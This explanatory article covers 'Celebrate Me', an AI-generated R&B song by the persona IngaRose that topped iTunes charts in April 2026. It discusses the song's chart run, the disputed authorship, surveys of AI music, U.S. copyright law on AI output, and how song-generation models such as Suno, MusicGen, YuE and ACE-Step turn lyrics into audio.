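# "Celebrate Me" by IngaRose, the AI-generated song that topped the iTunes chart in April 2026

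## What happened to "Celebrate Me" in April 2026?

"Celebrate Me" is an R&B song by IngaRose, a fictional singer with pictures and social media accounts. Nobody has identified a human singer behind the voice. Suno, a commercial service that turns lyrics and a description of a style into a song, generated the recording. The label Myers Music released it on 31 March 2026. In mid-April it reached number one in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Canada and New Zealand on the iTunes chart, which ranks songs by download sales in Apple's iTunes Store.

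On 17 April, Pop Base, an X account that posts pop-culture news, wrote, "The current #1 song on U.S. & Global iTunes is AI-generated." Pulse Nigeria's *AI-generated song tops global iTunes chart* (2026), an early news story about the post, quotes it. Other reports confirm that the song was #1 in the United States, but "Global iTunes" is harder to interpret because Apple ranks downloads country by country.

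### From release to number one, and after

The main dates are these:

- 31 March (Tuesday): Myers Music released "Celebrate Me".
- First half of April: the song spread on TikTok, where users set their own short videos to it. The blogger giacomo.mov (2026), in *AI Artists Are Topping the Charts in 2026*, put the number of these videos at more than 300,000 shortly after the song reached the top.
- 16 April (Thursday): the entertainment columnist Roger Friedman reported on his site Showbiz411 that the song was number one on iTunes.
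- 17 April (Friday): Pop Base published its post. News reports that day had the song at the top in all five countries, and counted five IngaRose songs in the U.S. top 100 that afternoon. On the same day Olivia Rodrigo released a new single, "Drop Dead".
- 21 August (Friday): the singer and actress Bette Midler attacked the song on Instagram and described it as "currently on the charts".

The song reached number one a little over two weeks after its release, and the TikTok videos appeared in between. Viral hits often follow this path, in which people hear a few seconds of a song in a short video and some of them buy it. The order of events does not show who the buyers were or how many copies each of them bought.

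"Celebrate Me" probably held first place on the U.S. iTunes chart for a few days. It was number one by Thursday 16 April at the latest and was still there on Friday afternoon, according to Friedman's *iTunes Gamed Again with Another AI Singer at Number 1* (2026). The evidence for when it lost the top spot is indirect, but its run may not have lasted much longer. Olivia Rodrigo's "Drop Dead" sold 45,000 copies in the United States between 17 and 23 April and led Digital Song Sales, Billboard's weekly download chart (RTTNews, *Olivia Rodrigo's 'Drop Dead' Debuts Atop Billboard Hot 100*, 2026), so it very probably led iTunes for much of that week.

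IngaRose still had songs on the chart after "Celebrate Me" lost first place. In a later article, *More AI Fake Songs, Singers Hit iTunes Chart*, Friedman (2026) counted two IngaRose songs among ten in the iTunes top 100 that he attributed to a single producer of AI music. He gave no titles, so "Celebrate Me" may not have been one of the two. In *Bette Midler Flames Chart-Topping AI Song as 'Cultural Genocide'*, Lindsay (2026) quotes Midler's post, written four months after the peak, as saying that the song was still on "the charts". Midler did not specify which charts, and her passing remark is weaker evidence than a dated chart listing. The song seems to have charted for some months, possibly with gaps, but the date it left the iTunes top 100 is uncertain.

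### The song and its singer

"Celebrate Me" is a soul song, in a woman's voice, about getting through hardship and giving oneself some of the credit. Midler called AI-generated art "cultural genocide" but conceded that "it's a good song". She accused the machine of stealing "every choke in the voice" and "every sorrowful sound" from human performers, which suggests that she found its imitation of a singer in pain convincing.

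Whoever is behind IngaRose marketed the act much as a label markets a new R&B artist, with an Apple Music artist page, about a dozen YouTube videos and a steady supply of singles, including "Feeling Good Today" and "Her Truth". After "Celebrate Me" reached number one, they used the act's account to thank listeners and present the song as an invitation for them to celebrate themselves.

The Instagram account, which had 228,000 followers when Friedman looked at it, disclosed its use of software in its description: "Human written lyrics, Real stories. Stems & arrangement refined using Suno." Stems are the separate layers of a recording, such as the vocal, drums and bass, which a producer can adjust individually. The description also invited singers who wanted to perform the songs, or who needed a writer, to get in touch. This suggests that the account was partly a way to advertise a songwriter's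 work, and that the recordings were something like demos. But people who heard the song in a TikTok video or bought it on iTunes could easily miss the disclosure, since they had no need to visit the Instagram profile.

The word "refined" also gives the software a smaller role than the press did. It suggests that somebody already had a recording and used Suno to polish it, whereas Friedman described a performer "created from whole cloth". This difference affects whether to call the song AI-generated or AI-assisted. An AI-generated song is a recording whose vocals and music come mainly from a generative model, even if a person wrote the words. An AI-assisted song is one that people made mostly themselves, using AI for some of the work, such as cleaning up a vocal or suggesting a drum pattern. IngaRose is an AI persona, meaning a named performer with pictures and accounts but no human singer.

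SIQA, which studied AI music that creators had submitted to it, objected that blanket rules for "AI-generated" music misclassify most of these creators. It found 81% of them "meaningfully involved" in the work, writing lyrics, directing the vocals or arranging, according to AI Musicpreneur, a site for people who make music with AI. The objection has some force as a point about effort, but it is less helpful to a listener who wants to know whether a person is singing. Someone can write every word of a song and direct the performance in detail while a model produces all of the sound. The definition above goes by the source of the sound, so "Celebrate Me" is AI-generated unless somebody shows that a person sang or played a substantial part of it. Human lyrics, if the Instagram description is accurate, would not change that.

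### What the chart counts

Someone who downloads a song pays once, keeps the file and adds one copy to the song's total, however many times they play it. A stream is a single play on a service such as Spotify or Apple Music, so one devoted listener can add hundreds. Apple offers both and publishes a separate chart for each, and people often confuse them. The iTunes chart ranks downloads and the Apple Music chart ranks streams, so a song that is number one on iTunes may not appear on the Apple Music chart at all.

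In its first week, Rodrigo's "Drop Dead" drew 27.9 million official U.S. streams and sold 45,000 copies, or about 620 streams for each copy. The Express Tribune's *Olivia Rodrigo's 'Drop Dead' debuts at no 1 on Spotify* (2026) reports about 10.7 million Spotify streams worldwide on the first day, 17 April. On that same Friday, Pop Base announced the AI-generated number one on iTunes, while a human singer had the number one on Spotify. Friedman noted in his later article that the AI songs in the iTunes top 100 did not appear on Spotify's charts, although Spotify carried them.

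Because of this split, a song can be number one on a sales chart, which counts purchases but not streams, without leading a combined chart, which counts both. The iTunes chart is a sales chart. The Billboard Hot 100, the main singles chart in the United States, combines sales and streams with radio airplay. In the week of the IngaRose news, its leader was "Choosin' Texas" by the country singer Ella Langley, then in its seventh week at the top, as Michigan Public (2026) reported on 23 April; "Drop Dead" took over in the following chart. In Britain, "Celebrate Me" led the UK iTunes chart on 17 April, while "Rein Me In" by Sam Fender and Olivia Dean was first on that date's official singles chart for an eighth week, according to the blogger Paul (2026), in *Charts*.

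| Chart, mid-April 2026 | What it counts | Number one |
|---|---|---|
| iTunes, U.S. and UK | Paid downloads in Apple's store | "Celebrate Me", IngaRose |
| Spotify, global | Streams on Spotify | "Drop Dead", Olivia Rodrigo |
| Billboard Hot 100 | U.S. streams, radio airplay and sales | "Choosin' Texas", Ella Langley |
| UK Official Singles Chart | UK streams and sales | "Rein Me In", Sam Fender and Olivia Dean |

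The charts also cover different periods. Apple updates the iTunes ranking often, so a burst of buying can lift a song to the top for an afternoon, while most official charts use totals for a whole week. Luminate, which supplies the sales and streaming data for Billboard's charts, explains in *Charts* that a chart week runs from Friday to the following Thursday. The known part of the IngaRose run spanned two chart weeks, because one ended on Thursday 16 April and the next began on Friday 17 April. The song's sales on those two days therefore counted towards different weekly totals, which made a high place on either weekly chart harder to reach.

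### Who compiles the "global iTunes chart"?

Apple's download charts are specific to its national stores. The music data company Soundcharts lists iTunes charts for 124 markets. Anyone who wants a worldwide ranking has to combine them.

The best-documented combination of the national iTunes charts is made by a hobbyist, a programmer from the Netherlands who goes by kworb and calls his website, kworb.net, his "personal playground". The *kworb.net* entry in musoW, the University of Bologna's catalogue of online music resources, lists the site as a service that aggregates data from iTunes, Spotify, YouTube and radio. Kworb's software collects the national iTunes charts, gives each song points for how well it does in each country and adds them up. If a song is on sale in several versions, only the highest-ranked one counts.

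These points "have absolutely nothing to do with sales", according to Kworb's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Kworb explains that if he weighted each country by its true share of the market, the United States and the United Kingdom together would dwarf all the others, and he wanted to show how widely a song was popular. A number one in a small country such as New Zealand therefore adds more to a song's total than its few sales there would justify. A song with moderate success in many countries can in principle finish above one that sells far more copies in a single large market.

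Even the national charts do not show how many copies a song has sold. Apple's data feed has included a popularity value, which Kworb explains as a song's sales relative to those of the number one, so a song with a value of 0.6782 is selling 67.82% as many copies as the number one. The value would be the same whether the number one was selling a hundred copies an hour or ten thousand.

Pop Base's post gives no source for its "Global iTunes" ranking, so it is not certain that the ranking came from kworb.net. But any such ranking has to come from a tally of national charts, and the meaning of the claim depends on how they were added up. Pulse Nigeria took it literally and told its readers that the song was "currently attracting more purchases than any other record in the world".

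That claim may have been partly right. According to Kworb, the U.S. and the UK would dominate a true sales ranking, and "Celebrate Me" was first in both, so it could well have been the most purchased download across Apple's stores at that moment. But a points total cannot establish this, and "any other record in the world" also includes CDs, vinyl and downloads from other shops. It is safer to say that the song led the iTunes charts of at least five countries at about the same time.

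### How the news travelled

Friedman published his article the day before Pop Base covered the story, under a headline accusing someone of having "gamed" iTunes. The article included the Instagram description and a comparison with Eddie Dalton, an AI-generated blues and soul singer with several songs on the same chart, but no sales records. Friedman guessed that IngaRose was "quite possibly also the brainchild of Dallas Little", the man in Greenville, South Carolina, behind Dalton.

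Of the two announcements, Pop Base's gave a chart position but didn't say who was responsible, so Pulse Nigeria's story named no maker for IngaRose. Friedman's suggested who that might be. Forbes and many smaller outlets covered the subject within days, and some details changed in the retelling. Friedman had written that Dalton had eleven songs on the chart "at one point" and still had more than half a dozen. Gadget Review's *Another Fake AI Performer Just Reached No. 1 on iTunes* used the present tense for the eleven songs, as if they were all still on the chart. The article opened with Little in Greenville "orchestrating something unprecedented" and referred to "chart manipulation" as if someone had established it. It also described IngaRose as "likely connected" to his operation, where Friedman had written "quite possibly", but gave no new evidence for the stronger wording.

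## Who made the song, and how much of it is human work?

Nobody has publicly confirmed who made "Celebrate Me". Friedman guessed that it was Dallas Little, the producer behind Eddie Dalton. IngaRose's own profiles describe a songwriter called Ingrid who writes the songs and uses Suno to record them. The Ingrid account is better supported, but only by the act's own publicity. A person may well have written the lyrics, and the voice is almost certainly Suno's, but the tune could have come from a person or from Suno.

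### The case for Dallas Little

Friedman had some reason to think of Little, whose Eddie Dalton songs were already on the iTunes chart when IngaRose reached number one. Little also owns Crunchy Records, a company where he makes AI music and videos under fictional names, according to Upworthy. The blogger giacomo.mov adds that he appears to be behind a country singer and characters called Cody Crotchburn and Cade Winslow.

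But Friedman gave no evidence for the connection. He cited no source, song credit or company record, and he did not report asking Little about IngaRose, although the two had recently been in touch. Around the end of March, Friedman published a written statement from Little in *AI Hit Music Maker Dallas Little, Creator of “Eddie Dalton,” Speaks* (2026). Little objected to the phrase "content farm" and said that he labelled every video as AI-generated, which Friedman disputed. Little also said, "All of the songs are written by me." He was talking about Eddie Dalton, and "Celebrate Me" had only just come out or was about to, so the statement doesn't show whether he made it.

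Little does not seem to have commented on IngaRose since, and his silence is hard to interpret. He wanted credit for Dalton's songs, so one might expect him to claim a number one too. But IngaRose's profiles tell a woman's life story, which a male producer would have discredited by coming forward as the author.

Other writers later repeated the attribution as fact. Some said journalistic investigations had established it, though they relied on Friedman's article. They also pointed to similarities in how the two acts made and released their music, but these are weak evidence because much AI music shares them. SIQA, a company that runs a chart of AI songs, found that 90.4% of the tracks submitted to it in early 2026 used Suno. It classed 31.7% as R&B or soul, more than any other genre, according to The AI Musicpreneur. Two strangers making AI soul songs that spring would probably have used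 the same software, and both could have released new songs every few weeks.

"Celebrate Me" came out on the label Myers Music, and none of the reports that link Little to IngaRose explains how he is connected with that name. This is only slight evidence against Little having made the song, because a small label can be not much more than a name someone enters when uploading a song, and one person can use several.

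### The case for Ingrid

The name Ingrid comes from IngaRose's Spotify biography. FBC News' *AI-driven song sparks dispute between Midler and Gibson* (2026), a reprint of an Entertainment Weekly article, quotes the version online in August: "Ingrid is a songwriter and human creator who writes from real life". According to the biography, she releases music as IngaRose and uses Suno "as a creative tool to help bring her original songs to life".

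The biography named Ingrid by late April, when giacomo.mov quoted a differently worded version in which she described the project as "her way of getting her work out into the world". Somebody therefore rewrote the text between April and August but kept the name and the basic story. If the biography mentioned Ingrid before Friedman published his guess, she can't have been invented in response to it, but it is unclear whether it did.

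IngaRose's artist page on Shazam has a longer self-description, in which the act answers a standard questionnaire in the first person. The writer says she wrote poetry when young "to express my raw emotions" and later turned the poems into songs. She names albums by Adele, Duffy and Lauryn Hill as her favourites because the singers seemed honest about their experiences. She says she wrote "You Never Choose Me", another IngaRose song, after someone she cared about betrayed her. Asked what is left on her bucket list, she says she hopes to write "for more artists, if they'll have me".

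These answers are more specific than most marketing copy. The story of the betrayal appears twice, word for word, the second time in reply to a question about a memorable career moment, which looks like someone filling in a form in a hurry. But the answers give no surname, home town or earlier work that anyone could check, and they do not mention AI. A marketing team or a chatbot could have written them.

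Whoever runs the profiles also benefits from the story. The Instagram account advertises for singers who need a writer, and giacomo.mov cites the trade publication Music Ally, which calls this strategy "Suno as calling card". A songwriter with a painful past would win such work more easily than an anonymous software user. But a real Ingrid could have the same motive. A songwriter who can't sing, or can't afford a studio, would have good reason to make recordings with Suno and then look for human performers.

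The Instagram, Spotify and Shazam texts agree, but this is weak evidence because the same person or team presumably wrote all of them. Even if Little is involved, Ingrid could still write the songs while somebody else produces and markets them. Ingrid may also be fictional, like IngaRose.

Songwriter credits or the distributor's payment records could settle who made the song. Streaming services and royalty societies publish such credits, usually under legal names. None of the reports that name Little or Ingrid cites either kind of record, or an interview with anyone who says they made the song. Entertainment Weekly contacted the Instagram account in August, but FBC News' reprint includes no reply. The reprint quotes the Ingrid biography and does not mention Little.

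In its September press release *Inaugural AI Music Awards Coming to Los Angeles This November* (2026), SIQA promised performances directed by the creators behind four other AI acts: Xania Monet, Olivia B Moore, Chaisen Hale and EJ Rogers. IngaRose was not among the acts it named. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly identified the person behind IngaRose.

### Which parts did a person make?

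"Celebrate Me" could combine human and machine work in several ways. A Suno user can type in finished lyrics, ask the software to write them, or upload a recording, such as a sung demo, for it to build on. The finished song may sound much the same in each case.

| Part of the song | What IngaRose's profiles claim | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics | A human wrote them | None published |
| Melody | Ingrid writes "original songs" | None published |
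| Voice | Nothing specific | No singer has come forward |
| Arrangement | Somebody "refined" it with Suno | None published |
| Images | Nothing specific | Entertainment Weekly saw many AI-generated pictures |

The claim about the lyrics is plausible. It appears on Instagram and Spotify, and the Shazam answers about poetry support it. People who use software for the music don't necessarily use it for the words. In SIQA's March submissions, creators reported using AI for vocals in 66.2% of tracks and for lyrics and songwriting in 40.3%. But nobody has published a dated draft of "Celebrate Me", and nobody can reliably tell from the finished words whether a human wrote them.

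Who composed the melody is less clear. "Original songs" would normally mean both words and music, but many people who write lyrics for Suno use it to generate the tune. The Shazam answers mention "turning those poems into songs" but don't include how this was done. The tune could be largely Ingrid's if she sang or played a melody and uploaded it, but if she only pasted in a poem and described a style, Suno composed it.

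The voice is the part most likely to come entirely from the software. The profiles credit no singer, and the Spotify biography says Suno helps bring the songs to life. The Instagram account invites singers to "bring these songs to life", which suggests that no human singer has done so yet.

Some listeners suspect that the voice borrows from a particular person. In a comment on Midler's post, quoted by FBC News, the singer Natasha Bedingfield said it "sounds like a lot of" Olivia Dean's "voice was used". Her impression does not show that anyone cloned Dean's voice. It could reflect imitation of Dean or a style of soul singing that Dean shares with many others.

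The two profiles differ on the arrangement. The Instagram phrase "refined using Suno" implies an earlier recording, whereas the Spotify phrase "a creative tool" could also describe a track that Suno generated from typed lyrics alone. An early demo, or the project's history in Suno, would show which it was.

Entertainment Weekly said the Instagram page had many AI-generated images. The article does not say which program made them or whether any resemble Ingrid.

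### How typical is this division of labour?

A survey by the Sonic Intelligence Academy (SIQA), a company that runs weekly charts of AI music, offers a limited comparison. According to The AI Musicpreneur, it covers 1,551 tracks that 828 artists from 57 countries submitted between 30 January and 31 March 2026. About two thirds of the submissions came from the United States. The artists described their own use of AI, and SIQA says people then checked the entries.

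SIQA sorted the tracks into three groups:

- **AI-Assisted (48.4%)**: a person did at least one of the main creative jobs and AI did others.
- **Human + AI Hybrid (33.0%)**: the artist used AI to clone their own voice.
- **Fully AI-Generated (19.2%)**: AI made the melody, lyrics, production and arrangement, and the person only wrote prompts and chose among the results.

The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, which is too large a gap to be rounding.

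A song can count as AI-Assisted under SIQA's categories even if a model made every sound in it, so the categories don't show that people did most of the work on four fifths of these tracks. The AI Musicpreneur's *SIQA classification framework*, which reproduces the definitions, gives "human songwriting with AI production and vocals" as one example of an AI-Assisted track. The site's author, who uses the same categories for a directory of AI artists, treats songwriting as decisive. If an artist wrote the original poems or diary entries, the author classifies the music as AI-Assisted, even when ChatGPT turned them into verses and Suno generated everything else.

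If IngaRose's profiles are accurate, "Celebrate Me" would belong to this group and not to the 19%. Other definitions would count it as AI-generated. Rareform Audio's *AI Music Hits a New Chart Barrier* describes a proposed music industry standard that would classify any recording with an AI-generated lead vocal as AI-generated. A recording would count as AI-assisted only if humans performed the lead vocal and the main instruments. SIQA's categories give more weight to who had the idea for a song, while the industry proposal emphasizes who performed it.

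A larger problem is that SIQA studied only people who chose to take part. It received 1,551 tracks in two months, while the streaming service Deezer was receiving about 60,000 AI-generated tracks a day in January, according to giacomo.mov. At that rate, Deezer received as many as SIQA's whole sample in less than 40 minutes. *Music streamer Deezer says more than 50% of daily uploads are AI-generated* (RightsTech, 2026) reports that the figure had risen to 90,000 a day by June. The sample's small size would not matter much if SIQA had drawn it at random, because a random sample of 1,551 tracks would normally put the share of fully generated songs within about two percentage points of the true figure.

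But artists enter an AI music chart because they want people to notice their work and don't mind the AI label. Someone who uploads thousands of tracks to collect royalties from fake plays has no reason to enter, and neither does a musician who hides the use of Suno. Both groups are probably missing from the survey, and the first is likely to make fully generated tracks, so the 19% is probably too low for AI music as a whole. The 90.4% for Suno is also based on submissions to SIQA, which makes it weaker evidence about the whole market than The AI Musicpreneur's reference to "commercial AI music" suggests.

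SubmitHub, a service that connects musicians with playlist makers and blogs, used audio-analysis software to scan more than a million songs released in July 2026. It judged that 23.2% were entirely AI-generated and that another 15.3% contained AI-generated audio that people had then modified, according to Politis' *AI Used in Almost 40% of Songs Released in July*. About 60% of the songs with any AI audio were therefore wholly generated, three times SIQA's share.

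Part of this difference comes from definitions. A detector analyzes only the audio, so it would probably count a Suno recording with human-written lyrics as entirely AI, while SIQA would classify it as AI-Assisted. The two figures also cover different months, and SubmitHub's software can make mistakes. But the gap is large enough that SIQA's percentages can't safely be applied to all AI music.

SubmitHub's data is also a reason to be cautious about what artists report. Of the artists whose music SubmitHub flagged as containing AI in 2026, 31% had said they used none, according to Mixmag Asia. The software may have misjudged some of their songs, but other artists presumably gave false answers, which are hard to detect in a survey that depends on disclosure. SIQA's checks may help with false claims about a voice, but it is difficult to see how a reviewer could establish who wrote a set of lyrics.

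SIQA also has a commercial interest in the subject. It has investment from the venture firm 1517 Fund and runs a registry where artists can verify their music, under the slogan "Verified, Not Flagged". Finding that most AI musicians are closely involved in their work helps it promote verification. The survey is still useful evidence about musicians who are open about using AI.

### Can anyone own the copyright?

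Under U.S. law, a recorded song usually contains two separate works. The musical work is the tune and the words, and the sound recording is a particular performance of them. Different people can own the two, so a person could have a copyright in the lyrics of "Celebrate Me" and none in the voice that sings them.

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in its January 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, that writing prompts for the generators then available does not by itself make someone the author of the result. Copyright protects only what a human author has created, and the system, not the user, determines how to carry out the instructions in a prompt. Trying repeatedly until a good version appears does not change this.

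If someone feeds their own writing or music into a generator and it remains recognisable in the output, they still own the copyright in that portion. This matters for lyrics because a verse that a user writes and types into Suno is a work in its own right, not just an instruction, and it survives in the finished song. People can also own creative changes they make to the output, or a creative selection and arrangement of generated pieces.

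For "Celebrate Me", the result depends on what Ingrid, or whoever made the song, actually did:

| Human contribution | What copyright would probably cover |
|---|---|
| A description of the style only | Nothing |
| Lyrics | The words |
| Lyrics and a melody in an uploaded demo | The words, and as much of the tune as Suno kept |
| Creative editing of generated stems | The edits and arrangement, but not the generated sounds |

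The courts have so far supported the rule that the author of a copyrighted work must be human. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld it in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture for which the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the sole author. The Supreme Court later declined to hear the case. Because Thaler had claimed no human author, the appeals court did not have to decide how much a person must contribute.

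A dispute over another picture is closer to a Suno user's situation. The artist Jason Allen used at least 624 prompts to develop an image with the generator Midjourney, and the Copyright Office refused to register it unless he gave up any claim to the parts the software made. Allen sued in a Colorado federal court in 2024, arguing that so much direction made him the author. If courts accepted that argument, a person who guided Suno through hundreds of versions of a vocal might also have a claim to the recording, which they would not have under the Office's approach.

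If Ingrid wrote only the lyrics, she could still object to someone copying the whole recording, because it includes her words. She would have a much weaker claim against someone who removed the vocal and used the backing track, or who set new words to a melody that Suno had composed. She could still sell the song on iTunes, since a store can charge for a recording even if no one holds the copyright in it.

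If a singer accepted IngaRose's invitation and recorded "Celebrate Me", that new performance would qualify for copyright protection, even if the Suno version that reached number one did not. Even a performance altered by AI can qualify. In 2024 the country singer Randy Travis, who has had difficulty speaking and singing since a stroke, released a song in which AI software made another singer's performance sound like him. The Copyright Office registered the recording, treating the AI as a tool applied to a human performance.

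## How does software turn lyrics into a finished song?

A song generator turns lyrics and a description of a style into a compressed code for a new recording, then expands that code into sound. Suno has not published how its models do this, but researchers have described several open song generators in detail, and these are the best available stand-ins.

### What a Suno user does

The user enters lyrics, often divided into verses and choruses, and describes the style. *Muse* (2026), a research project that used Suno to produce training material, gave Suno v5 style labels and lyrics with marked sections. Suno returned a complete song, with the voice and accompaniment mixed on one track, and the timing of the lyrics.

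Some users write long style descriptions. One description, in the Suno playlist *Celeste (Published And Unreleased Songs)*, is for a ballad in neo-soul, a modern form of soul music with jazz and hip-hop influences. It specifies 70 beats per minute, E minor, a piano lead, strings that swell in the chorus and a female voice, "breathy and intimate in verses, growing powerful in chorus". It also sets out the structure, from a spoken introduction to a piano and violin ending that fades out. It contains no melody, so the software has to supply one.

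The same request can produce a different song each time, so users generate several versions and pick one. The *Suno API* documentation from Apiframe, an unofficial reseller, lists two results for each request, numbered 1 and 2. Another page on Suno shows four songs with the same indie-pop description that range from 3 minutes 12 seconds to 4 minutes 13 seconds, though their lyrics may also differ.

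After choosing a version, the user can keep working on it:

- **Extend** it, so that the software continues the song from a chosen point.
- **Cover** it, which keeps the song but changes the style.
- **Replace** a part, such as a weak chorus.
- **Separate** it into stems, such as the voice and the drums.

Stems let a user turn down the drums, or delete the generated voice and record a human singer over the backing. Suno Studio, an editing program for the company's Premier subscribers, places stems on a timeline and can generate new parts to go with them, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm.

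### What Suno has disclosed

Suno released its current models, the v6 family, on 9 September 2026. In *Introducing v6*, Suno's chief executive, Shulman (2026), describes a main version for paying users, a less predictable one called v6-wild and a faster free one called v6-mini. Shulman says users can ask in plain language for a gospel choir to sing the chorus, or change the word "love" to "light" without altering the rest of the song. The record companies Warner and BMG helped train the models, according to *Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner and BMG* (Bonifacic, 2026).

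Suno also blocks direct requests for a song in the likeness of a known artist, its product chief told Axios (*Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026). The block may miss some requests, since one undated description on Suno asks for a ballad "in the style of Alicia Keys", though the user may have added the name afterwards.

None of this explains how the models work. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) compares 105 music systems and lists both Suno's architecture and its training data as undisclosed.

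"Celebrate Me" also came out before v6. The newest model at the time was v5.5, which Suno's *Introducing v5.5* (2026) dates to 26 March, five days before the song's release. That update let users record their own voice and have Suno sing with it, so a Suno vocal can resemble a real person who never performed the song. No one has reported which version IngaRose's recordings came from. Suno is retiring its older models, so outsiders may soon be unable to test the model that made the song.

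The open systems do the same job as Suno, and the best of them now sound about as good as its 2025 models. But two programs can produce similar songs in different ways, so Suno may not use the methods described below.

### How does a song become a short code?

A digital recording is a long list of numbers that trace the shape of a sound wave. At 32,000 numbers a second, a three-minute song in mono has 5.76 million. Early systems that generated audio one number at a time were very slow.

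A neural codec shortens the list. Its encoder converts the sound into a compact code, and its decoder converts the code back into sound. Developers train the two together on real recordings until the output closely matches the original.

MusicGen, the instrumental generator introduced in *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (2023), is a useful example because its settings are simple. Its codec divides each second of sound into 50 frames of 640 numbers and describes each frame with four tokens. Each token is the number of an entry in a table of 2,048. The first token gives a rough version of the frame, and each of the other three corrects the error that remains. Modrzejewski and colleagues compare this to a sketch followed by finer and finer corrections.

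For a three-minute song, the calculation is:

180 seconds × 50 frames × 4 tokens = 36,000 tokens

Each token takes 11 bits, so the whole song fits in about 50 kilobytes. The uncompressed recording, at the usual 16 bits per number, would take 11.5 megabytes, about 230 times as much. MusicGen worked in 30-second windows, so it could not make a three-minute song in one pass. It also did not generate sung lyrics.

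Other codecs use continuous values instead of tokens. The codec in *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) represents each second of stereo sound as 25 sets of 64 numbers. The developers call this 1,920-fold compression, but that figure counts only the time steps, which fall from 48,000 a second to 25. Each original step has two numbers, one per stereo channel, while each encoded step has 64, so the total count of numbers falls 60-fold, from 17.3 million to 288,000 for a three-minute song.

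Newer systems often produce a coarse code first and add the detail later. The table shows how long each code would be for three minutes of music. It includes two related open models, *YuE* (2025) and *YuE2* (2026).

| System | Code | Length for three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| MusicGen | 4 tokens, 50 times a second | 36,000 tokens |
| YuE, first stage | 1 vocal and 1 accompaniment token, 50 times a second | 18,000 tokens |
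| YuE, after second stage | 8 tokens for each of the two tracks, 50 times a second | 144,000 tokens |
| ACE-Step 1.5, plan | 5 tokens a second | 900 tokens |
| ACE-Step 1.5, sound | 64 numbers, 25 times a second | 4,500 frames |
| YuE2, musical outline | 25 tokens a second | 4,500 tokens |
| YuE2, sound | 64 numbers, 25 times a second | 4,500 frames |

A shorter code is easier to generate, but it leaves the decoder more detail to reconstruct. Heavy compression can dull the high frequencies and blur the stereo image.

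### How does the software write a new code?

There are two main methods, and many recent systems combine them.

**Token prediction** works much as it does in a chatbot. A transformer, a kind of neural network that can draw on everything earlier in a sequence, processes the style description, the lyrics and the music so far, then assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one of the more probable tokens at random, adds it to the sequence and repeats. YuE, for example, chooses from at most the 50 most probable tokens. Because the choice is random, the same lyrics can lead to different melodies.

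To save time, MusicGen predicts one token from each of its four levels at every step, with each level one step behind the level above. A three-minute song has 36,000 tokens but would take only 9,003 steps, one for each of the 9,000 frames and three more to finish the lower levels.

**Diffusion** starts with random noise and gradually turns it into music. In training, developers add noise to the codes of real songs, and the network learns to predict what they added. To make a new song, the software begins with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. Many recent systems use a close relative called flow matching, which mixes a song and noise in varying proportions:

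mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × song

Here t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the clean song). The network learns which direction leads from the noise to the song, and the software follows it in small steps. Each step updates every frame of the song at once. According to Modrzejewski and colleagues, DiffRhythm, an open system from 2025, can generate songs up to 4 minutes 45 seconds long this way, within seconds. Gong and colleagues trained a faster version of their model that needs 8 steps instead of 50, and report making a four-minute track in about a second on a data-centre chip.

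Working on the whole song at once also makes editing easier. ACE-Step 1.5 can keep most of a song's code fixed and regenerate only a chosen stretch to fit the music on either side. Suno may replace a chorus or a single word in a similar way.

Both methods need a way to make the music follow the request. A common technique is to run the network twice at each step, with and without the lyrics and description, and exaggerate the difference:

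result = without + w × (with − without)

A weight w above 1 pushes the song closer to the request but usually makes the results less varied. YuE uses 1.5 for the first section of a song and 1.2 for the rest. For the neo-soul ballad, a weight above 1 would make the network favour codes that sound more like a breathy voice over a piano.

When the code is complete, the decoder turns it into a recording. The code describes the sound of both the singing and the piano, so neither needs a separate program.

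### How do the words end up in the right place?

Lyrics do not show how long a singer should hold each syllable. A song generator has to learn this from recordings, where the accompaniment often makes the voice hard to hear.

To measure how much of the singing its codec lost, the YuE team ran speech recognition on 1,000 songs before and after compressing and restoring them. In mixes where the voice was 8 decibels quieter than the accompaniment, the rate of misrecognised words rose by more than 20 percentage points, compared with less than about 10 points for the isolated voice from such songs. YuE therefore gives the voice and the accompaniment separate tokens at each moment, and predicts them together so that they stay in time.

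The model also had trouble following the lyrics through a whole song. When the team put all the lyrics at the start, the model began to follow them less closely after about 3,000 tokens, which is about 30 seconds of music at YuE's rate of 100 tokens a second. After 6,000 tokens, or about one minute, it did not follow them at all. Training on longer sequences did not solve the problem, so the team divided each song into sections, 14 on average, and repeated each section's lyrics just before its music.

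Diffusion models do not generate a song in order from start to finish, so they need another way to time the words. Some are given the start time of each word or line. Others learn the timing through attention, a set of weights that link each moment of the music to particular words. Gong and colleagues score these weights on whether they cover all the lyrics, follow the lyrics in order and form clear links. Their score had a correlation of more than 95% with human judgments of whether the singing matched the words, and they used it as a reward in further training.

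### How does a song stay coherent for minutes?

MusicGen represents audio as a sequence of tokens, in which a chorus that returns after a minute is 12,000 tokens away from its first appearance. A model that predicts only short-range patterns could produce convincing sound throughout and still drift into a different tune.

Many systems from 2026 reduce this problem by planning the song before producing the sound. In ACE-Step 1.5, a language model sets the tempo, key, length and structure, and generates the coarse code of five tokens a second. A diffusion model then adds the detail. For the neo-soul ballad, the language model would set the tempo to 70 beats per minute, the key to E minor and the order of the sections, and the diffusion model would produce the piano and voice.

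YuE2 goes further and first writes a readable score, with the melody, chords and sections in a text form of musical notation. A user can change a note or chord in the score and generate the recording again. The score also tended to improve the music. When experts compared songs that the same model made with and without a score, they preferred the song with one overall in 49.3% of judgments and the song without one in 34.6%, with the rest ties.

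A plan can also introduce errors. Developers usually train the second model on accurate plans taken from real recordings, but when it makes a new song, it uses the first model's plan, which may contain mistakes that were absent from the second model's training data.

### How good are the results?

The most direct way to compare song generators is to play people two songs without telling them which system made each. The YuE team did this in January 2025 with 40 researchers, including seven trained musicians, and 42 songs from each system. YuE roughly matched the commercial generators Udio and Tiangong and beat Hailuo, but lost to Suno v4, which came first on every aspect of musical quality.

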